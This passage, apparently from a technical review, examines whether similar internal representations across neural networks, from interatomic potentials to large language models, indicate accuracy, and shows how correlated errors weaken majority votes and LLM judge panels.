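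A network with one neuron per layer shows why small weights remove the freedom. If the product of its two weights must be 4, they could be 4 and 1, whose squares add up to 17, or 2 and 2, whose squares add up to 8. Minimising the sum of squares makes the two weights equal in size, so only their shared sign is undetermined. In larger networks, a rotation or reflection remains undetermined.

Braun and colleagues also show that, among the networks with the lowest training error, those that do best on a second dataset differ from the standard least-squares solution only in how they treat input directions absent from the original training data. An image of a cow on sand has such directions if all the cows in the training data stand on grass. The hidden representations of the training inputs contain no information about these directions, so in this setting they do not indicate how accurate a network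 will be on the second dataset.

The result does not rule out learning something from representations of the new inputs themselves. It also concerns all possible solutions, but actual training may produce some of them more often than others. For example, the representations of ordinary MNLI sentences in the 100 BERT models described earlier did carry some information about accuracy on HANS.

### What training usually produces

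A proof that two networks can compute the same function with unrelated representations does not show that developers will often encounter such pairs. Davari and colleagues say that some of the transformations they studied may not occur in many applications, and they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent appears to favour solutions with small norms, the ones whose representations reflect the task.

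Their experiments with nonlinear networks fit this reply. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. Ordinary training produced representations that reflected the ten classes. They needed a separate optimisation to make the activations for 1,024 images look like two elephants while preserving the predicted labels for the whole training set.

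It is also easy to change these networks while keeping their outputs exactly the same, for example by adding neurons with zero outgoing weights, or by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues tested networks altered by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons. The changes did not affect test error, but when the researchers added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplicated neurons were more robust because their noise partly averaged out.

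Similarity is thus easier to interpret for networks trained the same way than for networks of unknown origin. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with downloaded pretrained models, because the user may not know or control how they were trained. A hospital comparing classifiers from several suppliers may have the same problem.

The results also depend on the similarity measure. In the comparison of robust networks, only neighbour overlap was lower for images with different predictions. In the *ReSi* benchmark, neighbour overlap also tracked output differences between BERT models on film reviews better than the other main measures. Klabunde and colleagues recommend using several measures, treating them as exploratory, and checking any conclusion with separate experiments. For classifiers with the same labels, one such check is to compare their predictions directly.

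## Models of molecules and materials that fail in the same way

So far, similar representations have not guaranteed similar predictions. Another danger is that models' representations may become more similar when the models all do badly. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. They compared 59 models, most of them models of molecules, materials or proteins, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On familiar materials, the more accurate models had representations closer to those of the best model. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did poorly but represented the molecules in almost the same way.

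### Predicting energy from the positions of atoms

Most of the relevant models are machine-learned interatomic potentials. An interatomic potential is a function that gives the potential energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. Chemists use them to simulate how atoms move and judge which arrangements are stable. Quantum-mechanical calculations, usually with density functional theory (DFT), give accurate energies but take a lot of computation. A machine-learned potential is a neural network trained to reproduce these results quickly.

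As *Machine learning interatomic potentials and orientational defects in polymers* (2026) explains, most of these networks add up one energy per atom and derive the forces from the total:

E = Σᵢ Eᵢ and Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ.

Eᵢ depends only on atom i and the atoms within a fixed distance of it, rᵢ is the position of atom i, and Fᵢ is the force on it. Some newer models predict the forces directly.

The task is regression, so accuracy means a small average error in energy, not a high share of correct labels. Two regression models rarely give exactly the same wrong answer, but their errors can be correlated.

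Edamadaka and colleagues represented each structure by the average of its atoms' vectors in a model's last hidden layer. They sampled 50,000 structures from each of two datasets, treating OMat24 as in-distribution and OMol25 as out-of-distribution. OMat24 contains over 118 million structures of inorganic materials, many with atoms pushed away from their resting positions. OMol25 contains over 100 million molecular structures, including organic molecules, biomolecules, electrolytes and transition metal compounds.

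The labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are only approximate. Edamadaka and colleagues justify the first label, for OMat24, by saying that most models that use 3D positions were trained on it. Their list names OMat24 as training data for 15 of 34 such models, although most of the others were trained on similar collections of inorganic materials. The two versions of Meta's UMA model were trained on both OMat24 and OMol25, so neither dataset was new to them.

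### Accurate models are closer to the best one

Edamadaka and colleagues measured accuracy on familiar materials using 1,000 structures from OMat24. The models were trained on two sets of DFT calculations with different reference energies, so the researchers fitted a linear function of the number of atoms of each element, subtracted its predictions from every energy, and compared what remained. The larger version of UMA, with 1.4 billion parameters, had the lowest error.

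They then measured every other model's similarity to UMA with centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), a local version of CKA. CKNNA counts the inner products of structures i and j only if j is among the nearest neighbours of i in both models. They used 25 neighbours.

Models with lower energy errors were more similar to UMA. Weak models also differed from each other, perhaps because each had learned its own flawed solution. Ranking a pool of models by average similarity depends on weak models differing in this way.

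Shared training data may explain part of the trend. Models trained on OMat24 have an advantage when the test materials come from OMat24, and UMA was trained on it too. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that, on these materials, training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to EquiformerV2 models trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on other data. But the trend also held within model families. EquiformerV2 models trained on the same data became more similar to UMA as they grew larger and more accurate, which a difference in training data cannot explain.

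Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, also object that Edamadaka and colleagues did not compare their scores with those for randomly paired inputs, a check that Gröger and colleagues made for image and language models. If the chance level rises faster than the score as models improve, correcting for it can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the correction changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. That test took the highest score over many pairs of layers, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues compared only last hidden layers, so the trend they reported may well remain after correction. Shi and colleagues propose testing interatomic potentials in this way but leave it to future work.

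### Information imbalance

The evidence from unfamiliar molecules comes mainly from a measure called information imbalance. It shows how well closeness in one representation predicts closeness in another. For models f and g and N structures, one computes it as follows:

1. For each structure, find its nearest neighbour in f.
2. Look up that neighbour's rank in g, where rank 1 is the nearest structure and rank N − 1 the furthest.
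3. Average these ranks over all structures and multiply by 2/N.

In symbols,

Δ(f → g) ≈ (2/N) · ⟨rank in g, given rank 1 in f⟩.

If the two models have the same nearest neighbours, Δ is almost 0. If the models are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1.

The measure has a direction, unlike CKA. Suppose a molecule's shape depends on two angles that vary independently and evenly over the full circle. Model f represents both angles, and model g represents only one. With 1,000 molecules, a molecule's nearest neighbour in f has nearly the same two angles, so it is also close in g, and Δ(f → g) is about 0.04. Its nearest neighbour in g can have any value of the other angle, so Δ(g → f) is about 0.52. The lower value from f to g shows that f contains the information in g and more.

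Edamadaka and colleagues plotted both directions for every pair of models. On OMat24, the pairs were spread out, and many pairs of weak models had values near 1 in both directions. On OMol25, most pairs had low values in both directions, so the models carried almost the same information. The most similar models were those with the same training data on OMat24 and those with the same architecture on OMol25.

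Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models lack features they would need for large, complex molecules and share an incomplete representation that depends on their architecture. Later experiments make this plausible by showing how much a network can represent without training. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) trained probes to predict properties of crystals from the embeddings of two potentials, Orb-v3 and UMA, and of copies of both with random weights. Training the networks raised R² by only 0.03 to 0.06 for density, stiffness and the density of magnetic moments, but by 0.38 to 0.41 for a measure of stability that compares a crystal's energy with that of competing materials. Two networks could therefore represent the simpler properties of an unfamiliar molecule similarly while both lack the features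 needed to predict its energy.

Two perfect representations would also have an information imbalance near 0, so this measure alone does not show that anything is missing. Edamadaka and colleagues estimated that the representations need about 10 dimensions for both OMat24 and OMol25, so the models did not reduce the new molecules to a few simple features. Evidence that the shared representation is poor has to come from the models' errors.

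### The measure decides the answer

CKNNA, a local measure, gave the opposite result, with models more similar on OMat24 than on OMol25. Distance correlation, a global measure, takes two models' tables of distances between all pairs of inputs, centres the rows and columns of each table, and correlates the two. It gave the same result as information imbalance, with models more similar on OMol25.

A constructed example with 50,000 structures and two pairs of models shows how both results can be true. The two models in pair A give a fifth of the structures the same 25 nearest neighbours and the rest unrelated neighbours. The two models in pair B sort all structures into the same 100 groups of 500, but order the structures within each group in unrelated ways.

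| Pair | Share of 25 neighbours in common | Information imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 0.80 |
| B | 5% | 0.01 |

Pair A is more similar by neighbour overlap and pair B by information imbalance. In pair B, a structure's nearest neighbour in one model has an average rank of 250 in the other, which is too far to be among the 25 nearest but very close in a list of 50,000. If the groups in pair B corresponded to the elements in a molecule, both models could encode its composition but represent the arrangement of its atoms differently, and that arrangement also affects its energy.

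Edamadaka and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 2 to 2,500 on sAlex, another set of inorganic materials, and the order of the similarities hardly changed. But the models had been trained on this kind of material, so the check does not cover the molecules on which local and global measures disagreed.

Someone without labels who used CKNNA would see agreement fall on the new molecules and might suspect a problem. If they used distance correlation instead, they would see agreement rise and might trust the models more. Edamadaka and colleagues prefer distance correlation for unfamiliar inputs, because close neighbours may mean little there, but in this case it would give false reassurance.

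### Other comparisons of interatomic potentials

The measures also disagree on materials like those in the models' training data. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven potentials on about 283,000 atoms in crystals. They described each atom by its cosine similarity to 100 reference atoms, which puts all the models' representations in the same space. A global score based on Procrustes alignment was above 0.86 for models in the MACE family, but neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models. The overlap was close to zero between Orb-v3 and the equivariant models, whose architecture guarantees that the predicted forces rotate with the atoms.

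This conflicts with the results of Edamadaka and colleagues, who found that the version of Orb-v3 that derives its forces from the energy was strongly aligned with MACE. Shi and colleagues point out that one comparison used averages over all atoms in a structure and the other used single atoms. The reference atoms may also contribute to the disagreement, since Li and Walsh report much higher neighbour overlap in the original representations.

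Models with low similarity can still contain the same useful information. After removing the effect of which elements were present, Stepurko and Laulainen found that Orb-v3 and UMA shared only about a quarter of their neighbours. Yet probes trained on Orb-v3 worked almost as well on UMA once a linear map had converted UMA's representation to Orb-v3's, with scores changing by at most 0.05 for each of the nine properties tested.

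Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, instead tried to reconstruct all of one model's features from another's. With a single linear map, the average error between four potentials was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 usually means the map recovers nothing. Both findings can be true if the properties depend on only part of each representation. Chorna and colleagues explain that the training task constrains the features only weakly, so a model could store the energy in one feature and unrelated information in the rest.

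Protein models can agree for another reason. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as similar to each other as the most similar comparable pairs of small-molecule models. Shi and colleagues suggest that a protein's nearest neighbours may often be its evolutionary relatives, which have similar sequences and similar structures. Two models could then agree by recognising relatives, without having learned much about how proteins fold.

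### How strong the evidence of shared failure is

Edamadaka and colleagues say that almost all models perform poorly on OMol25, but they show energy errors for only one, a version of Orb-v3 trained on OMat24, whose errors were clearly larger on OMol25 than on OMat24. Some of the difference may come from the labels, because the two datasets use DFT methods whose energies are not directly comparable. They also don't test whether the models overestimate and underestimate the energies of the same molecules. The study therefore shows that the models share representations under a shift that probably makes most of them less accurate, which is weaker evidence than shared errors would be.

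The distribution shift also differs between models. UMA's training data included OMol25, and the researchers ran UMA in its molecule mode for this test. MACE-OFF, a version of MACE for organic chemistry, was trained on a different set of molecules. If the representations of models trained on molecules were as similar to the rest as those of the other models, unfamiliar data alone could not explain the shared representation. Analyzing the models that weren't trained on molecules separately would make the result easier to interpret.

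The result was different on a second set of molecules, QM9, which contains about 134,000 small organic molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. Edamadaka and colleagues also call this set out-of-distribution, but the models grouped by training data, as they had on familiar materials. More accurate models also had representations closer to those of the best model, measured by distance correlation on 1,000 molecules. The best model here was a version of Orb-v3 instead of UMA.

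Similarity was therefore related to accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset and apparently misleading on another. QM9's molecules are small and near their resting shapes, while OMol25's are larger and more varied, so the size of the shift may explain the difference. Two datasets are too few to show at what size of shift the relationship changes.

### Alignment together with performance

MACE-OFF is an exception to the trend on QM9, where it predicted energies accurately but was only weakly aligned with the other strong models. Choosing a model for small organic molecules by alignment would therefore have ruled out an accurate one.

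Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF's low alignment was still informative. They suggest that the model found a solution specific to small organic molecules, and point out that Orb-v3 did much better on GMTKN55, a more varied set of chemical tests. The low alignment could also reflect MACE-OFF's different training data. Either way, one model is not enough to show that alignment predicts how well accurate models transfer to new tasks.

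Under their rule, a model comes close to being a general "foundation model" only if it performs well and is highly aligned with other models that perform well. Alignment can therefore help to choose between models already known to be accurate, but it cannot replace measuring accuracy. Identifying the other strong models also requires labels, and the best model differs between OMat24 and QM9, so a reference chosen on one dataset may not be the best on another.

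Unlabelled data might still show warning signs, such as models grouping by architecture instead of training data. Checking for this requires a pool of models that vary in both. The models did not group this way on QM9, even though QM9 was also unfamiliar to most of them.

Comparing a model with its own earlier version may be more practical. Li and Walsh describe a MACE model fine-tuned on additional copper data. Its representations of gold atoms, which were absent from the new data, collapsed towards zero, and it wrongly predicted that two gold atoms repel each other. Another fine-tuning method kept both the representations and the predictions for gold stable. The collapse can be detected without labels, but it indicates failure only if the earlier version was right about gold.

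## Language models that are more alike on the problems they fail

The study of molecules did not establish how badly most of the models did on the unfamiliar inputs. Test questions with known answers avoid this problem because researchers can sort them by how many models get them right. Usama and Chang (2026) did this for language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* and found that the models' representations were more alike on the problems that most of the models failed.

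The researchers used 16 open models from eight families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (multi-step math problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). For each problem, they recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

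Usama and Chang classified problems by how many of the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters solved them. These models' accuracies ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%. The 201 problems solved by at most 4 models counted as hard, and the 224 solved by at least 10 counted as easy. For each group of problems, Usama and Chang averaged linear CKA over all 91 pairs of models. They repeated the comparison with two larger models added, and with four base models, which were not trained to follow instructions.

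| Models | CKA, hard problems | CKA, easy problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 models | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| Four base models | 0.962 | 0.827 |

For the base models, "hard" means that none of the four solved the problem, and "easy" means that all four did. The paper gives the gap between hard and easy problems for these models as 0.117, although the two values differ by 0.135. Neighbour overlap for the 14 models was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584 on easy ones.

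Usama and Chang split the problems separately for each pair of models. CKA was 0.959 where both models were wrong, 0.935 where only one was right, and 0.897 where both were right. The convergence hypothesis suggests the opposite, that models should be most alike where they represent the world correctly. The split also tested whether models have similar representations simply because they give the same answer, right or wrong. CKA was higher where the two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). These values are averages over 11 middle layers, so they may not match those in the table.

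These groups are similar in size on average. Based on the number of problems at each difficulty level, both models in an average pair were right on about 242 problems and both were wrong on about 230.

### Diffuse attention as a possible cause

Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make the models' attention more diffuse. An attention head in a language model assigns a weight to each token of the prompt and passes on a weighted average of information from those tokens. The entropy of the weights aᵢ,

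H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ,

is 0 if all the weight is on one token and highest if every token has the same weight. A head that spreads its weight evenly takes a plain average of the prompt, whatever it learned in training. If many heads do this, different models should end up with similar representations.

In six models, each tested on 200 problems, attention was more diffuse (higher in entropy) on problems that fewer models solved. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude, so entropy accounted for about a fifth of the variation in difficulty. Usama and Chang point out that this does not establish a cause.

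Prompt length might explain the correlation more simply. Evenly spread attention has an entropy of log 100 = 4.6 over 100 tokens and log 400 = 6.0 over 400. If the harder problems also had longer prompts, entropy would rise with difficulty even if the heads worked the same way on easy and hard problems. The analysis does not control for length.

### Small groups and wide representations

Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA, without the correction for small samples. They acknowledge that small samples are a problem and say that centring the activations and checking neighbour overlap mitigate it. Centring doesn't help, because ordinary CKA already includes it.

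A CKA of 0.9 is not evidence of strong similarity here. Each group has about 200 problems, while a model with 7 billion parameters typically represents a prompt with about 4,000 numbers per layer. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two unrelated random representations with 4,096 dimensions would have a CKA of 0.953 on the 201 hard problems and 0.948 on the 224 easy ones, both higher than the measured values. The chance level for real representations is lower, but the study has no shuffled control to show how much lower.

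The same applies to the five problems that all 14 models solved. The models' CKA on these problems was 0.912, which Usama and Chang partly attribute to the small sample. With only five inputs, almost any two wide representations would score that high.

However, group size does not explain the gap between hard and easy problems. The chance levels above differ by only 0.005, and the approximation gives a difference of less than 0.03 for any width. In the base models, the easy group was smaller, with 100 problems to the hard group's 173, so inflation should have raised its CKA more, but its CKA was lower.

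Inflation could still differ between the groups if hard problems spread the activations over more directions. Suppose both models have a participation ratio of D, and their CKA would be s with unlimited data. On n inputs, ordinary CKA is then roughly

(s + D/n)/(1 + D/n).

If s were 0.8 for both groups, D would have to be about 190 for the hard problems and 40 for the easy ones to produce the measured values. A difference that large seems unlikely, though the paper does not report D. Neighbour overlap is also hard to explain this way, since its chance level is similar in the two groups, at 2.5% for the hard problems and 2.2% for the easy ones.

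A corrected estimate with a shuffled control would show how much of the similarity is real. For example, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports that with 25,000 inputs, the corrected CKA for shuffled pairs is at most 0.0005.

### The mix of benchmarks

The kind of text in each group is a more serious concern. The result differed greatly between the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
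| --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |

On GSM8K, CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed must work alike, while science and common-sense questions can be answered correctly in several ways. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, formal logic should behave like mathematics.

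The four gaps average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the benchmarks are pooled. Some of the pooled gap may therefore come from how many problems each benchmark contributed to the hard and easy groups. The paper does not report those counts.

A constructed example shows how the mix alone can change CKA. Two models both represent whether a text is a mathematics problem or a science question, by two values that lie 6 apart. Each model also has ten features of its own, with variance 1, that are unrelated to the other model's. If a share q of the texts is mathematics, the shared feature has a variance of 36q(1 − q), and

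CKA = v²/(v² + 10), where v is that variance.

When the text is split equally between the two kinds, v is 9 and CKA is 0.89. When the split is one quarter to three quarters, v is 6.75 and CKA is 0.82. This gap in CKA is as large as the one Usama and Chang found, even though the models are the same in both cases and difficulty is not a factor.

Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness, because a more even mix of benchmarks can raise it by several points. If a problem's neighbours always come from its own benchmark, two random sets of five neighbours will overlap by about 10% when the benchmark has 50 problems and by 2.5% when it has 200.

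The gaps within ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA cannot come from the mix of benchmarks. But splitting 200 problems by difficulty may leave some very small groups, and CKA is more inflated in small groups. With a participation ratio of 50, for example, unrelated representations would have a CKA of 0.70 on 20 problems and 0.33 on 100. If most of the science questions were easy for these models, the hard ones would have a higher CKA simply because there were fewer of them. Comparing equal numbers of hard and easy problems within each benchmark, with corrected CKA, would rule out both benchmark mix and group size as explanations.

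Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, provide independent evidence that the similarity between models depends on the choice of texts. They compared 16 language models by RSA on several sets of sentences. The average similarity was 0.52 for different phrasings of the same task, 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning, and 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. Similarity also fell when they removed word meaning or sentence structure.

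### Untrained networks score higher than trained ones

Usama and Chang also computed CKA for networks with the same architectures but random weights. Over all 800 problems, the untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes the models less similar.

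Inflation may explain much of the 0.864 score, since unrelated noise with 4,096 dimensions would score 0.836 on 800 inputs. It cannot explain all of the similarity, because the untrained networks also shared 59% of their nearest neighbours. The trained networks shared 44%, and less than 1% would be expected by chance.

Untrained networks can share neighbours because they receive the same inputs. Two prompts that share many words are likely to have similar representations in any network, trained or not. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed this effect in image networks. In the first layer, two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 images, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy had a CKA of 0.95.

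Their remedy uses a third table of similarities between the raw inputs. They find the multiple of it that best fits each network's own table, subtract it, and compute CKA on what remains. The randomised pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. But the correction hardly helped to predict accuracy after a shift. Across 50 networks tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the rank correlation between each network's distance from the most accurate one and the gap in accuracy between them rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

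The most useful test for the language models would be to compare untrained networks on the hard and easy problems separately. Untrained networks cannot solve either group, so if they showed the same gap, the texts would have to be the cause. The paper's baseline covers all the problems together.

The finding that training reduces similarity also depends on how similarity is measured. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared pairs of image networks that differed only in their random seed. It used Procrustes alignment and scored the match by correlation, with cross-validation to limit chance matches. Trained networks scored on average 145% higher than untrained ones in the first half of the layers and 494% higher in the second half.

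### Earlier and later layers

Usama and Chang rescaled all the models to the same depth of 20 layers. The gap in CKA between hard and easy problems was absent in the first 8 layers, appeared in the middle layers, and was largest at layer 18, where it was 0.189. They take this as evidence that the gap comes from reasoning rather than from how the models encode the text. However, later layers also represent what a text is about, so a late gap does not rule out an effect of text type.

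Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers into two stages, split at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The difference exceeded 0.40 for 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but produce their answers differently.

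The same paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with this result. For the embedding layer, where each token still has a fixed vector, it reports 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies, but unrelated vectors would score well above zero in ordinary CKA. A more likely reason is that all the prompts end with the same token, so its vector is identical for every problem and centring reduces it to zero.

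Other findings on the late layers are mixed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes a text for which layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, both near the end, shared most of their nearest neighbours. A LessWrong forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, reports that similarity between families drops sharply, but only in the last few layers.

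Even a real drop in representation similarity would not prove that the models reason differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models whose outputs remained very similar even though they were trained to have low CKA with each other.

### A probe carried from one model to another

Usama and Chang also asked whether different models' activations contain the same information about which problems the models will get right. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether its answer was correct, then used the probe on another model's activations to predict whether that model's answer was correct. If this worked, a developer could train a probe on a model whose errors are known and use it to flag likely errors in a model whose answers haven't been labeled as right or wrong.

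The transferred probes were right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each model, success or failure, would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the gain was about 3 percentage points. The paper does not explain how a probe can be transferred between models whose layers differ in width. Even when the widths match, the transfer requires some mapping between the two models' neurons, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

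The probe might also have learned only to recognise the benchmark. Suppose a model solves 80, 60, 40 and 30% of the problems in four benchmarks of equal size. It solves 52.5% of the problems overall, but someone who knew only which benchmark each problem came from could predict success or failure with 67.5% accuracy. Such a probe would be of little use within one benchmark, or for X-rays all of the same kind.

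When Usama and Chang removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed. In a larger test with eight models, 5.5% changed. They conclude that the models encode information about correctness without using it to answer. The results would also fit a probe that recognises the kind of problem rather than correctness, because knowing that a question comes from a difficult benchmark does not supply the answer.

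### Evidence from other language models

The models that Usama and Chang tested date from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have replicated the difficulty result on newer ones. The result could differ for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, since the activations at the end of the prompt come before that reasoning.

Wu and Khosla come closest to an independent check, though they did not sort texts by difficulty. Their models include recent versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used a version of RSA that counts only pairs of nearby sentences, and found a similarity of about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, compared with 0.53 over all pairs. By this measure, language models agree much more on broad distinctions between texts than on fine ones. The high scores on the four benchmarks may likewise reflect broad differences between mathematics, science and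 everyday scenes.

The LessWrong post, by a self-described newcomer to the field, used corrected CKA on 10,000 passages. Small models from different families, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, averaged 0.05 to 0.11 across pairs of layers, while two Llama models of different sizes averaged 0.61. Including layers at different depths lowers these averages, but even the highest score between families, 0.23, was far below the 0.83 that Usama and Chang report for easy problems.

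### Difficulty and distribution shift

Usama and Chang compared hard and easy problems from the same four benchmarks, so they did not measure how a distribution shift affects similarity or accuracy. A hard problem is not necessarily out-of-distribution, since a model can struggle with a mathematics problem after seeing thousands like it and still find a question in an unfamiliar format easy. Sorting the problems into hard and easy also required the correct answers.

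If the result holds and a shift makes inputs harder in the same way, similarity would rise as accuracy fell. A hospital that relied on a drop in similarity to warn it of errors would then get no warning. If it sent a radiologist the X-rays on which its models agreed least, it would tend to send the ones the models read correctly.

Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite in image networks. They measured similarity and accuracy on 17 sets of images that differ from ImageNet photographs, such as stylised versions of them. The early layers of two networks with different seeds stayed about as similar as on ordinary images, but the later layers became less similar. The networks were more similar on the sets where accuracy fell less. This correlation was minimal in the early layers and grew stronger with depth.

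The two studies differ in many ways that could explain the conflict. Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of one architecture on altered images, while Usama and Chang compared different architectures on ordinary text. For molecules, too, whether similarity rose or fell depended on the measure. Without labelled examples from a similar shift, a developer cannot tell whether higher similarity on new data is a good or bad sign.

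## Language models that choose the same wrong answer

People often check a language model's answer by asking several models and trusting the majority answer. Developers do the same on a larger scale with panels of "judges", language models that grade the output of other models. Both practices treat agreement as evidence of correctness, although neither compares the models' representations. Agreement is weak evidence if models tend to make the same mistakes.

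### How often two wrong models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair, it computes the share of the questions both models got wrong on which they chose the same option. This excludes agreement that arises only because both models are right.

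| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on that leaderboard exceeded the chance level, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, showed the same trend.

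Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose every model that errs picks the three wrong options with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10%. Two such models would agree on 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of their joint errors, even if they chose independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one and so attract the more accurate models. The cause of the agreement matters little to someone who relies on consensus, but agreement that comes from a tempting option is not evidence that two models work alike.

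*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) looked for shared errors on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 questions. Its estimate of how often models would choose the same wrong answer by chance accounts for each model's preference for certain option letters, but not for tempting wrong options in particular questions.

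| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The results were statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, though 12 questions are too few to show that Opus differs from the other two. Ding calls the comparison exploratory. The models also made the shared errors with high confidence. When Ding asked a model the same question repeatedly, GPT-4.1 gave its usual wrong answer about 85% of the time and the Claude models about 78%.

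All four models failed six of the 46 questions. On one of them, the answer key lists B and every model chose D. Ding notes that some of the questions may be ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case the models' shared answer could be right.

More recent models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

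This figure is probably not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because Manrique and colleagues give no chance level and do not define the average precisely. If they counted the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random would score 67%, and a question that only one model failed would score 100%.

### What a majority vote gains and loses

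Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

The vote is therefore almost 10 points more accurate than any one model. Now suppose that all three models are wrong on the same 10% of the questions and that each errs independently on one ninth of the rest, so each is still 80% accurate. The vote is then right on 86.9% of all questions. The table gives the vote's accuracy in other cases.

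| Questions on which all models err together | One model | Vote of 3 | Vote of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| 15% | 80% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Adding models to a vote removes only their independent errors. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this for voters who share an influence, such as the same training data. As the number of voters grows, the error rate of the vote approaches the probability that this influence makes a typical voter more likely to be wrong than right.

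With more than two options, the result of a vote also depends on whether the wrong models choose the same option. If 6 of 15 models are right, the right answer gets the most votes when the other 9 split evenly over three wrong options, but loses when all 9 choose the same one.

Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (1 for wrong and 0 for right). For the nine models in the second row of the table, ρ is 0.44 and n_eff is about 2. However large n becomes, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. The number describes how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, not how accurate the vote is. The nine models reach 89.9%, but two independent models with the same individual accuracy would reach only 80% if a coin toss settled ties.

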